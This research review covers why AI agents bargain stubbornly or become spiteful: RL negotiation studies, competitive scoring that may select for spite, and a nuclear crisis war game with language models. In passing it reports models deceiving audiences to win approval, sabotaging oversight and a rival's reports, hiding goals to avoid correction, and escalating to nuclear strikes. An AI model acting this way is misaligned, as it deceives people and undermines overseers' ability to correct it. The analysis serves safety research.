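An agent with accurate beliefs about its rival can still hold out for too much. Training won't necessarily remove this habit, because an agent benefits from being stubborn as long as most other agents give way.

In the earlier example, stubborn agents that insisted on $80 out of $100 spread until they made up 60% of the population. A milder demand does less damage. Suppose the stubborn agents demand $60, which leaves a flexible partner with $40, and everything else stays the same. If a share s of the population is stubborn, a stubborn agent averages 60(1 − s) dollars and a flexible one averages 50(1 − s) + 40s dollars.

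Stubborn agents do better on average until their share of the population, s, reaches 20%. At that share both kinds of agent average 48, so selection stops changing the mix. Two stubborn agents then meet in 4% of encounters, and those encounters end without a deal.

If the stubborn agents demand x instead of 60, their share settles at (x − 50)/50. With a demand of 99, they would make up 98% of the population, and 96% of meetings would fail. The model does not favour milder demands. An agent demanding 70 that joined the population where stubborn agents demand 60 would average 56, while everyone else averaged 48. Greedier agents would therefore keep spreading as long as flexible ones accepted any demand.

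Flexible agents could prevent this by following Yudkowsky's rule and refusing 40 just often enough that stubborn agents gain nothing by holding out. But an agent that follows the rule gets about 33 on average from each stubborn partner, while one that always gives way gets 40. Agents that leave the refusing to others therefore do slightly better while any stubborn agents remain.

Economists have found a similar range of outcomes. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) shows that toughness can survive selection in a two-stage demand game and waste almost all of the surplus. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, selection eliminates responders who are committed to rejecting low offers, unless proposers can see the commitment. *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004) finds that visible toughness can benefit a bargainer because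 opponents adjust to it, but that selection leads to only moderate toughness under one important class of bargaining rules.

### Pretending to be stubborn

Even a few stubborn agents can affect bargaining, because rational agents have a reason to imitate them. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two agents, each with a small chance of being obstinate, meaning that it demands a fixed share and never accepts less. A rational agent can make the same demand and wait. If it backs down, it reveals that it was pretending and ends up conceding the other side's whole demand. Each agent therefore waits for the other to give in, and the delay makes a deal worth less to both.

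Suppose A and B are equally patient, each demands 60 out of 100, and each has a 1% chance of being obstinate. B concedes at a rate that makes waiting and conceding equally good for A, so A can expect no more than the 40 it would get by conceding at once. The same is true of B. Together they lose about 20 of the 100 to delay, although both are almost certainly rational.

A does better by demanding less. If A asks for 50 while B still asks for 60, B can accept 50 immediately and would gain only 10 more if A gave in. B therefore keeps waiting only if A seems likely to give in very soon, and when A doesn't, B quickly concludes that A is obstinate. In Abreu and Gul's equilibrium, B gives in at the start 60% of the time, and A's average payoff rises from 40 to 46. If the chance of obstinacy is one in a million instead of 1%, B gives in at the start 94% of the time, and delay and waste disappear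 as that chance approaches zero.

People also imitate obstinate bargainers, as participants did when Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2008) introduced them into laboratory bargaining in *Bargaining and Reputation*.

The penalty on rationality that Clifton mentions comes from *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining* (Abreu and Sethi, 2003), which offers a reason why some agents would really be obstinate. However small the penalty, a stable population must include some agents that follow fixed rules. The theory doesn't determine how much they waste. In an earlier version, Abreu and Sethi (2001) found stable outcomes ranging from immediate agreement to the loss of the entire surplus.

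### A negotiator that repeated its demands

Reinforcement learning produced a stubborn bargainer almost a decade ago. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 typed negotiations in which two people divided books, hats and balls. The items were worth different points to each person, neither could see the other's values, and both got nothing if they didn't agree.

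The researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate these conversations, but it compromised too easily. They then used reinforcement learning to train a tougher version, which practiced by negotiating against the imitator. Before each message, this version simulated how the conversation might continue. The scores below are out of 10, and a failed negotiation scores zero.

| Negotiator | Deals with the imitator | Deals with people | Its score against people | People's score |
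|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 88% | 77% | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Tougher version | 94% | 57% | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The tougher version tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The imitator it practiced against usually gave in, but people often preferred to get nothing. When people did agree, the tougher version scored 8.0 against the imitator's 6.2, but the failed negotiations cancelled out this gain. Its stubbornness was therefore a mistake even by its own standard, though one that didn't show up during training.

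### Five models haggling over prices

Newer language models are less rigid. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, the economist Dirk Bergemann and colleagues had five models haggle over consumer goods. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, in 15,000 negotiations overall. The seller posted a price first, and the two sides had ten rounds to agree. Each knew only its own reservation price. In two thirds of the negotiations, some price would have benefited both sides, and the table covers only those negotiations. "Share" means the part of the surplus a model got when it reached a deal.

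| Model | Share as buyer | Deals as buyer | Share as seller | Deals as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

o3 got the largest share and closed the most deals in both roles, although a model that demands more might be expected to close fewer. As a seller, it opened at about three times the lowest price it could accept, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up an average of 55% of its remaining margin per round.

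Suppose o3's lowest acceptable price is $100. It opens at $304 and, conceding at its average rate, then asks for $192, $141 and $119. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the slowest to concede, would open at $206 and move to $160, $134 and $120. Both sellers' fourth offers are about the same, but o3 gives buyers more chances to accept a high price. Economists call this price discrimination, because buyers who resist less pay more. As a seller, o3 took 88% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 68% from a copy of itself.

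Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst as a buyer. It gave up 67% of its remaining margin per round, more than any other buyer, and its negotiations were the shortest. Bergemann and colleagues argue that such quick concessions reveal how much a buyer is willing to pay, so the seller has little reason to lower the price. This explains the model's small share better than it explains the lost deals, because the researchers measured concessions only in completed deals, and a buyer that keeps raising its offer should find it easier to close one. They also describe the model as cautious and quick to walk away, which better explains the lost deals. The same model did reasonably well as a seller.

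These patterns come from only five models, all from 2024 and 2025. The prompts also recommended aggressive opening offers and gradual concessions, so the tournament partly measured how well each model followed this advice.

o3 made high demands but would lower them to reach a deal. Two copies of it agreed in 99% of the cases where a deal could benefit both. But its pressure did harm some opponents. GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5% of the cases where no price could benefit both sides. Haggling over a hair dryer is also weak evidence of whether a model would concede in a military crisis.

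### Making the same model tougher, then softer

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two small open models, Qwen3 with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to imitate transcripts of another model, DeepSeek-R1, negotiating with itself. Next, they used reinforcement learning in negotiations against GPT-4.1. The model being trained attempted each negotiation eight times, and the updates favoured the attempts that scored better.

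The table shows how the models did against GPT-4.1 when a worthwhile deal was possible. The first figure in each cell is the model's share of the surplus in completed deals, and the second is the deal rate.

| Trainee | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B as buyer | 22%, 70% | 41%, 86% | 20%, 70% |
| 8B as seller | 33%, 80% | 61%, 70% | 32%, 78% |
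| 14B as buyer | 23%, 97% | 45%, 72% | 22%, 96% |
| 14B as seller | 39%, 97% | 58%, 49% | 40%, 99% |

Imitation roughly doubled the models' shares in most cases, but the models usually closed fewer deals. The 14B seller lost half of the deals that could have benefited both sides. The exception was the 8B buyer, which had negotiated so badly before training that imitation probably taught it some basic competence. Reinforcement learning then restored the deals and erased the gains in share. The same pattern appeared against o3-mini, which took no part in the training.

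Bergemann and colleagues trace this reversal to the reward:

R = 0.5 R_parsing + 0.5 R_execution + 0.5 R_constraints + R_utility.

R_parsing and R_execution measure whether the simulator could read and run the model's commands. R_constraints falls if the model accepts an offer worse than one it refused earlier, or proposes terms worse than ones its opponent has already rejected. R_utility is the model's share of the surplus, or zero if the model makes no deal or makes one that leaves it worse off than no deal.

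Suppose a seller loses money on any sale below $100 and meets a buyer who will pay at most $90. If its commands work and its offers are consistent, the seller scores 1.5 whether it walks away or sells for $90 and loses $10. The updates depend only on differences between scores, so they don't train the seller to prefer walking away. In other negotiations, agreeing to a deal earns extra points. For example, a deal that gives the seller 30% of the surplus scores 1.8.

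The 8B seller seems to have learned to accept deals too often. When no worthwhile deal was possible, it sold to o3-mini at a loss in 4% of cases before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller almost never did this at any stage. Bergemann and colleagues suggest an explicit penalty for loss-making deals but haven't tested one.

They also attribute the models' softer demands to the reward, because a deal can earn points for utility and walking away can't. The 14B seller's results fit this explanation. Multiplying its share by its deal rate gives its average take, which was 38% of the surplus before training, 29% after imitation and 40% after reinforcement learning. The softer approach earned more after reinforcement learning because the seller had been losing more from missed deals than it gained by holding out.

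In the other three cases, imitation increased the average take and reinforcement learning then reduced it, from 35% to 14% for the 8B buyer. R_utility should have discouraged this, and the training also penalised the models for moving too far from their behaviour after imitation. Better-formed commands might have made up for the lost points, but the reward doesn't seem to fully explain the drop. It is also unclear why the models ended up so close to where they had started.

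### Reinforcement learning that produced a tougher buyer

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports the opposite result with a larger Qwen3 model. The researchers trained it as a buyer against a fixed copy of the same model. A deal at price P earned

(B − P) / |B − C|,

where B is the buyer's budget and C is the seller's cost. Ending without a deal earned zero, and a bid above the budget earned −1. Walking away therefore scored better than making a bad deal.

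Before training, the buyer opened close to its budget. Over the first 12 rounds of updates it learned to open much lower, and between rounds 12 and 20 it demanded so much that the seller often walked away. It then made more moderate opening offers and closed more deals. By round 60 it was opening low again but still closing about 90% of deals. In one test, a seller had paid $23.24 for a bottle of cologne and the buyer had $56 to spend. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and soon offered its whole budget. The trained buyer opened at $10 and paid $30.

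The fully trained buyer closed 92% of possible deals with its practice partner but only 75% with GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 was the buyer, it closed 91%. Even so, the trained buyer earned more than twice GPT-5.4's average reward. When the researchers told the practice partner to beg for a higher price, the trained buyer's deal rate fell to 77%, compared with 89% for GPT-5.4.

The two experiments differ in the reward, but also in the size of the model, its opponent and how strongly each update changed it. But within Bergemann and colleagues' experiment, the same 14B seller closed 97% of deals at first, then 49%, then 99%. A misaligned AI's bargaining style could likewise depend more on what its last stage of training rewarded than on what it wants.

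Whether the AI has a reason to change that style depends on how holding out affects its earnings. After imitation training, the 14B seller would have earned more by conceding sooner, so it had a reason to change. The buyer trained to be tough did not, because it earned more overall even though more of its negotiations failed. None of the models was rewarded for hurting its opponent, so spite isn't needed to explain the failures.

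### Would more varied practice help?

Bergemann and colleagues suggest training against many different opponents. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller to negotiate with several buyers at once while limiting how many messages it could send. They report that its strategies also worked on buyers with unfamiliar negotiating styles and budgets, which gives some reason to think that what a model learns can carry over to new opponents. The result may not extend to two AIs dividing a resource, because they have nobody else to turn to, while a seller with other buyers waiting loses little when one walks away.

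Varied practice could also just teach the agent whichever habit earns more on average. In the 60–40 example, suppose an agent has to treat all its partners the same way. If 10% of them are stubborn, holding out earns an average of 54 and giving way earns 49. If 30% are stubborn, holding out earns 42 and giving way earns 47. The mix of partners affects which habit the agent learns, but either habit is wrong for some of them.

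An agent that can tell its partners apart does better. If it demands 60 and settles for 40 only when its partner won't move, it averages 58 in the first case and 54 in the second, as long as it loses nothing by finding out which partner it faces. Training with varied partners would therefore reward an agent for recognising when to give way. But when two such agents meet, both demand 60 and wait for the other to back down, as in Abreu and Gul's model. If they practised against each other, they would lose from that delay and could learn to demand less.

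## How scoring agents against each other could select for spite

In those bargaining experiments, a model's reward depended only on what it got for itself. Developers could instead score agents against each other, for example by running two in the same environment and keeping whichever does better. An agent can then win by making its rival do worse, and many rounds of this selection may produce spiteful agents, which value a rival's losses for their own sake.

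### Keeping the higher scorer

Suppose an agent can take an action that lowers its own score by 1 point and its rival's by 3. Training that rewards the agent's own score discourages this action. But if training keeps whichever agent scores higher, selection favours the action, because it gains the agent 2 points on its rival. Training could also reward an agent's own score minus β times its rival's. The action then changes the reward by 3β − 1, which is positive when β is more than a third.

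*How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes two evolutionary models that differ in which strategies spread. In the standard model, strategies spread if they earn more than the population's average, and spite dies out. In a version by Morgan and Steiglitz, strategies spread if they beat the opponents they meet. If a harmful action takes 1 point from the agent that uses it and 3 from its rival, agents that use it beat those that don't by 2 points, so they spread until everyone uses it. Each agent then loses 4 points per meeting.

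Spite helps an agent less when it has more rivals. If five agents compete and the action hurts only one of the other four, the agent loses 1 point but lowers the others' average by only 0.75. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) similarly finds, in an evolutionary model of the ultimatum game, that spite becomes rarer in larger populations when selection is strong. But if only the top scorer survives, an agent with one close competitor could still gain by hurting it.

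In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so a purely selfish agent and a spiteful one would play identically. Training on such games alone therefore neither favours nor discourages spite.

### Less room for a deal

Suppose each agent values an outcome at its own payoff minus β times its rival's. In the example of the resource worth 100, a fight gives each side 40, which each now values at 40 − 40β. A accepts a share x only if

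x − β(100 − x) ≥ 40 − 40β.

The lowest share it accepts is therefore (40 + 60β)/(1 + β). If B is equally spiteful, the range of deals both prefer to fighting is 20(1 − β)/(1 + β) wide. The last column below shows how highly both sides can rate their own chances of winning while a deal is still possible.

| β | Lowest acceptable share | Width of the range | Highest estimate that allows a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
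| 0 | 40 | 20 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 41.8 | 16.4 | 58% |
| 0.25 | 44 | 12 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 46.7 | 6.7 | 53% |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50% |

Spite narrows the bargaining range, just as a less destructive fight would. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* gives two reasons. A spiteful agent minds the destruction less because its rival suffers too, and it enjoys winning more because its rival ends up with less.

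Mild spite alone wouldn't prevent a deal. But the two agents that each put their chance of winning at 60% could agree only on an even split, and they would fight if either were slightly spiteful.

### Four routes to spite

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes four ways training could produce spite. One is the mechanism above, where harming others is a direct proxy for high reward.

Imitation could also lead to spite. A model trained on the behaviour of people who retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them may learn to value retaliation. When people take revenge, they tend to match the punishment to the offence rather than to what would deter the next one. Negotiators also often overestimate how much the other side's gain comes at their expense.

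Spite could also come from a failure to generalise. Suppose two agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single defection forever. Since neither defects, neither carries out the punishment, so training cannot correct its harshness. An agent might then apply the same punishment to a trivial offence in a new setting, or it might have come to want the punishment for its own sake.

Finally, scoring agents against each other could select for spite because spite can serve as a commitment device. If rivals can see that an agent would accept large losses to hurt them, they may concede.

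Possajennikov (2000), in *On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences*, and Bolle (2000), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, studied this route mathematically. One case of their model can be read as two firms that sell the same product at a price of 30 minus their total output, with no production costs. If both care only about profit, each produces 10 and earns 100. Suppose instead that one firm counts each dollar its rival earns as a loss of a third of a dollar, and the rival knows it. The spiteful firm produces 12 and earns 108, while the rival cuts back to 9 and earns 81. If both are spiteful, each earns about 84. A firm therefore earns more by being spiteful whether its rival is selfish or spiteful, although two spiteful firms earn less than two selfish ones. In this case, the stable amount of spite is a weight of one third on the rival's profit.

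This advantage depends on the rival seeing the preference and adjusting to it. In Possajennikov's *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* (1999), only selfish preferences are stable when preferences are hidden. Alger and Weibull's *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (2018), a wider review, concludes that evolution favours pure self-interest only if preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. A training run with a few agents might not meet the population condition.

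A rival could also protect itself by fixing its output regardless of the spiteful firm's preferences. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, shows that spite is no longer the only stable outcome once agents can do this. If working out a best response also carries a small penalty, the stable strategy in a single game is to always take the ordinary self-interested action.

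Spite can return when agents play many games, because one general preference may be easier to maintain than a separate rule for each game. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated agents that divided their time between a game in which players' actions strongly hurt each other and one in which they slightly helped each other. Even a small share of the harmful game produced spite, and raising that share above about 10% barely increased it. When the two effects were equally strong and equally common, mild altruism evolved instead. The researchers penalized separate rules heavily enough that a general preference would almost always win, so the simulations don't show how likely this is in practice.

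### Predicting spite without knowing the goal

It is hard to predict what a misaligned AI will want, but it may be easier to predict whether it will want others to fail. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk illustrate this with SmartVault, an imaginary AI that guards a diamond and reports to human overseers. Its developers can't tell whether it has learned to report the truth or just whatever the overseers will believe.

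Suppose developers train two SmartVaults together and repeatedly keep the one that earns more reward. Each then benefits from lowering the other's reward. Either may learn to sabotage its rival's reports, whether its goal is to be truthful or only to win approval. The developers could remove this incentive by scoring each system separately, even if they still couldn't make either one honest.

Human evolution offers a comparison. An observer who saw our ancestors compete and cooperate could have predicted that people would sometimes want to help or harm one another, even though the observer might not have guessed what in particular people would want.

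For competitive scoring to select for spite, it has to shape a system's preferences before the system has a goal of its own and understands how training works. After that, the system may do whatever scores well in order to keep its goal and be deployed. It would then sabotage a rival when sabotage was rewarded, without coming to value the harm.

The Center on Long-Term Risk considers how the outcome would depend on whether training is highly path-dependent, meaning that what a model learns early strongly affects what it becomes. If it is, an early habit of harming rivals could become part of the model's final goal, though researchers would still need to predict which habits form and how they combine. If training isn't very path-dependent, the result depends instead on what it rewards and which solutions are easiest for the network to learn. A system rewarded for outscoring others might then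 adopt outscoring them as its goal. But if networks tend to learn some unrelated goal and hide it, changing the scoring rule won't help.

A grudge against one training partner would do little damage after deployment, so the disposition also has to extend to new rivals. Training in several competitive environments makes a general disposition more likely, because a general rule such as "work out what the other agent wants and prevent it" is simpler than a separate grudge for each environment.

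Finally, spite has to survive later training. A strategic agent would try to protect its spite, like any other preference, but early dispositions can be fragile. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) trained a model to show compassion for animals and then trained copies of it on other material. On 30 test questions, the compassion score fell from 60% to 36% after helpfulness training but didn't change significantly after training on code. Whether spite survived might similarly depend on what the agent was trained on next.

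### What experiments have found

To test the argument directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same games, rewarding one for its own score and the other for its lead over a rival. They could then give both copies a chance, in an unrelated task, to harm a stranger at a loss to themselves. Nobody seems to have published this experiment with language models, so there is little evidence that competitive scoring produces spite.

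The closest result is in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, where Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, and it also became more selfish and individualistic in other tests, including the dictator game and a questionnaire about narcissism and rivalry. Rewarding a model on one narrow task can therefore change how it treats others in other settings. But the model was rewarded for its own payoff, and keeping more for oneself is different from giving up some of one's own payoff to make someone else worse off.

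El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to compete for an audience. A model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post, a simulated audience chose between them, and training reinforced the winner. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten cases. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, while in Llama's it fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%. The models were deceiving the audience to win its approval, and neither version could damage the other. El and Zou tested the models only on the kinds of task used in training.

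*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports a similar side effect in bargaining. Training either the buyer or the seller for its own gain made that side a stronger but less honest bargainer. Deception was again useful to the model, so spite isn't needed to explain the result.

Models can also behave aggressively without any competitive training. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), prompts that turned a debate into a zero-sum contest made models boastful, inflammatory and aggressive, while ordinary debates produced only a little boasting. Some models reacted more strongly than others, but the differences didn't track general ability. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that models tended to cooperate when prompts described several rounds and a game that wasn't zero-sum. A hostile response may therefore reflect how a model interprets its situation and be weak evidence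 about its goals.

Research on other kinds of harmful training suggests that a disposition learned in one area can spread to others but may be easy to remove. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice in a narrow area, such as car maintenance. Training on ways to cheat at real coding tasks didn't have this broad effect, though it increased deception and sabotage of oversight. When training on insecure code had made a model misaligned, further training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment. Researchers would have to repeat this with spite to know whether it is as easy to remove.

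Competitive training may also teach less than developers intend. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding only wins and losses didn't reliably teach models to play games with hidden roles, because the final result was too sparse and noisy a signal. A signal too weak to teach a model how to win may also be too weak to make the model spiteful.

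Developers have practical reasons to use competitive games anyway. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by self-play on three zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. One model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34% to 44.5%. They tested the models on reasoning and other games but not for hostility. The code is public, so other researchers could train the same models and add that test. Adversarial training can also serve safety. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) cites work in which an attacking model helps make a defending model more robust.

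### Competition can also teach cooperation

An agent that competes repeatedly may learn that harming others brings retaliation. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) found that purely selfish learning rules are unstable in most classic two-player repeated games. Selection on long-run payoffs favours learners that also give weight to others' results.

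Training against varied partners can help agents learn to cooperate. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trained agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a mixture of other learners and simple fixed strategies. The agents had to work out whom they were facing during each game and adapt. This made them open to extortion, but when two agents tried to extort each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents that trained against only one other learner ended up defecting.

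Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reliably produce cooperation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained several language models on three games in which individual gain conflicts with the common good. Each model was rewarded only for its own payoff, but all of them became greedy and ended up with low payoffs as a result.

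The researchers then used Advantage Alignment, which takes account of how an action affects the other player. Its updates favour actions that help an agent's partner if the agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt the partner if the agent has done worse. The resulting agents earned more together and resisted exploitation by greedy ones. But they also learned to punish, and the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that agents trained to punish harshly may come to value punishment for its own sake.

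These experiments rewarded agents for their own payoffs. If agents are scored only on their lead over a single rival, they gain nothing from mutual cooperation. Two cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma earn more than two defectors, but both pairs end in a tie. In a larger tournament, two agents that cooperate can both pull ahead of the rest. Harmful behaviour doesn't necessarily win such tournaments. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), the models that behaved safely ranked highest.

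The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore recommends selecting agents by absolute performance where possible, and replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. It thinks rivals might offer worse deals to an AI they believed was less spiteful, but expects this effect to be small. Its empirical team now focuses on malevolent personas in language models, according to its *Summer Update 2026*.

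Developers will still want agents that sometimes punish broken agreements, so they need a way to distinguish deterrence from spite. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) was an early attempt to measure related behaviour. It used scenarios in which a model chose a harsh, proportionate or lenient punishment, but both people and a language model had trouble writing scenarios with the right incentives. Researchers could also vary whether anyone will learn of the punishment, as with refusals in the ultimatum game, because a vengeful agent may accept a loss to punish even in secret.

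## Models as rival leaders in a nuclear crisis game

In many contests an agent wins by harming its rival, so doing harm isn't always a sign of spite. This makes the best-known experiment on language models in conflict hard to interpret. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two hostile nuclear powers. The models used nuclear weapons in almost every game and never made a concession. This could be the kind of stubbornness and aggression that training might leave behind, or sensible play in a game that rewarded only victory.

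In an earlier experiment, in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated eight nations at a time, with the same model running all eight. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, according to a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Several of the models tended to escalate. Payne used newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) and gave them more room to bluff, build a reputation and misjudge each other.

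### How the game worked

Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. The scenarios included a race for scarce minerals, a test of an alliance and a crisis in which each side feared the other would strike first. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

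On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced its intended move, and then privately chose its actual one. Both sides' actions took effect at the same time. The models chose from 30 options: eight conciliatory ones, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender; a return to pre-crisis positions; and 21 kinds of pressure or attack, up to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score between −95 and 1,000, which the models didn't see. The side that chose the higher-scoring option gained territory in proportion to the difference between the scores. A side won immediately if it led by 5 points of territory. Otherwise, the side that was ahead at the end won.

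The game also included accidents. When a model chose nuclear signalling or anything more severe, there was a 5–15% chance that the game would replace its choice with an option up to three steps higher. Only that model was told that this was an accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its rival that an escalation had been unintended. Rivals treated the accidents as deliberate, which Payne sees as a bias that people share. But as with the announcements in Fearon's model, a rival would have had little reason to believe a claim that an escalation was accidental, because a model that had escalated on purpose could have made the same claim.

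### Signalling, battlefield use and all-out war

The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation. The last column counts the games in which at least one side reached each level.

| Level reached, or exceeded | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Battlefield nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
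| Threat to destroy cities | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% | 14% |

All-out war happened in three games, and two of those wars were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and several strikes on military targets in the other, but the accident rule turned both choices into attacks on the enemy's capital and population. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. Payne's essay, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), also distinguishes the accidental wars from the deliberate one.

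News reports often blurred these levels. Live Science's headline, *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*, omits that most of the strikes were on battlefields. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) at least quotes Payne on this point. A King's College London press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), adds to the confusion because the paper gives the same figure for games in which both sides signalled and for games in which at least one side reached the level of battlefield use. The figure for battlefield use may be slightly too high because it includes threats to destroy cities, which rank above battlefield use even if nobody has fired a nuclear weapon.

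The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that accidents could only make an action more severe, and that the results count these accidents as the models' behaviour. It also points out that no model chose battlefield nuclear use or anything more severe in more than 11% of its actions. A game contains about 31 choices, so even an action a model rarely chooses can occur in most games.

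### Misreading a rival's restraint

Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Gemini overestimated its rivals' aggression by 55 points on average, GPT-5.2 underestimated it by 43, and Claude had almost no bias. These averages mostly reflect errors about nuclear moves, because neighbouring conventional options are about 10 points apart and neighbouring nuclear options are often 100 or more apart.

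In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 kept predicting that its rivals would show restraint, and showed restraint itself. It lost all four of these games against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, often by escalating sharply near the end, which its rivals failed to predict. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude had 3.98 of the 5 points it needed to win and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. Claude predicted a nuclear test, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities and won. In another game, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war.

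These cases fit well with DiGiovanni's concern that agents will mostly know each other from lower-stakes encounters. GPT-5.2's past behaviour was a reasonably good predictor of its moves until the deadline changed what it stood to lose. The models were predicting a rival's next move, not who would win, so their errors don't establish mutual optimism. But a leader who expects a rival to hold back has less reason to make concessions.

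Announcements didn't help much either. When Claude chose low-level actions, they matched what it had announced 84% of the time. When it chose more serious ones, it usually went further than it had announced.

Payne suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 restrained and that a deadline can override that restraint, but nobody outside OpenAI can check. The games with deadlines also had scarier scenarios, such as an imminent first strike or the overthrow of the government, so the deadline may not be the only reason the model became less restrained.

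### Was there anything to gain from settling?

No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options. The mildest action they took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times (about 7% of their choices). This counts as a bargaining failure only if some agreement would have been better for both sides.

In the example of the resource worth 100, A and B could gain from a deal because each would lose 10 by fighting. Payne's scoring deducted nothing for fighting. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the result depended on territory, which one side could gain only if the other lost it. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the two sides' expected results add up to 1 whether they fight or not, so the surplus is zero and no settlement could leave both better off. The exception was mutual destruction, which would have ended the game if both sides had chosen all-out war on the same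 turn, but they never did.

In some games, one side started slightly behind. Territory doesn't move when both sides choose equally forceful options, so that side would have lost if a truce had lasted until the end.

A side that made a concession worsened its own position. Suppose A launches a full-scale conventional assault, which scores 80. If B returns to its pre-crisis positions, which scores 0, the gap is 80. If B instead makes a moderate withdrawal, which scores −53, the gap is 133, so B loses about two thirds more ground. One conciliatory option included proposing a ceasefire, but the published rules had no way for the rival to accept it.

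But escalation could rescue a losing side. In a game between two copies of Claude, the eventual winner was 3.95 points behind on turn 5. Two turns later, it threatened to destroy cities, while the other copy threatened only military forces.

If only winning counts, a player facing defeat on the last turn also has reason to gamble. A nuclear strike with a 10% chance of reversing the result is better than certain defeat, because annihilation counts the same as a narrow defeat. GPT-5.2's behaviour near deadlines fits this logic.

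The prompts also encouraged escalation. In their wording, the winner of the race for minerals would take everything, the side that hesitated in the first-strike crisis faced annihilation, and backing down in the alliance scenario would drive allies away. Commenters in a Hacker News thread posted by nick238 also found a line in the game's code that described nuclear options as potentially "important strategic tools".

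The refusal to concede is therefore poor evidence that the models are stubborn bargainers. By the game's scoring, the clearest mistake was GPT-5.2's restraint when there was no deadline. Its game against a copy of itself ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. This was the only game in which neither side reached the level of battlefield nuclear use, and the scoring did not reward that restraint.

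The scoring may also explain why threats rarely worked. If yielding means losing, only a very frightening threat makes yielding worthwhile. By one of Payne's counts, rivals de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions, and by another, after only 14% of the more severe ones.

A real leader would care about more than the final score. Payne assumed a leader would want to keep the state secure, although the code doesn't make this explicit. By that standard, both sides could have gained a great deal by avoiding nuclear strikes, and the models played recklessly. It's also odd that the models never made even a symbolic concession, because the smallest one scored only 5 points below returning to pre-crisis positions. Payne suggests the models may have thought any concession would ruin their reputation, or that training makes escalation easier to learn than giving in. It's unclear from the games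 whether the models were trying to win, trying to protect their country or imitating the leaders in Cold War stories.

### Objectives or training text?

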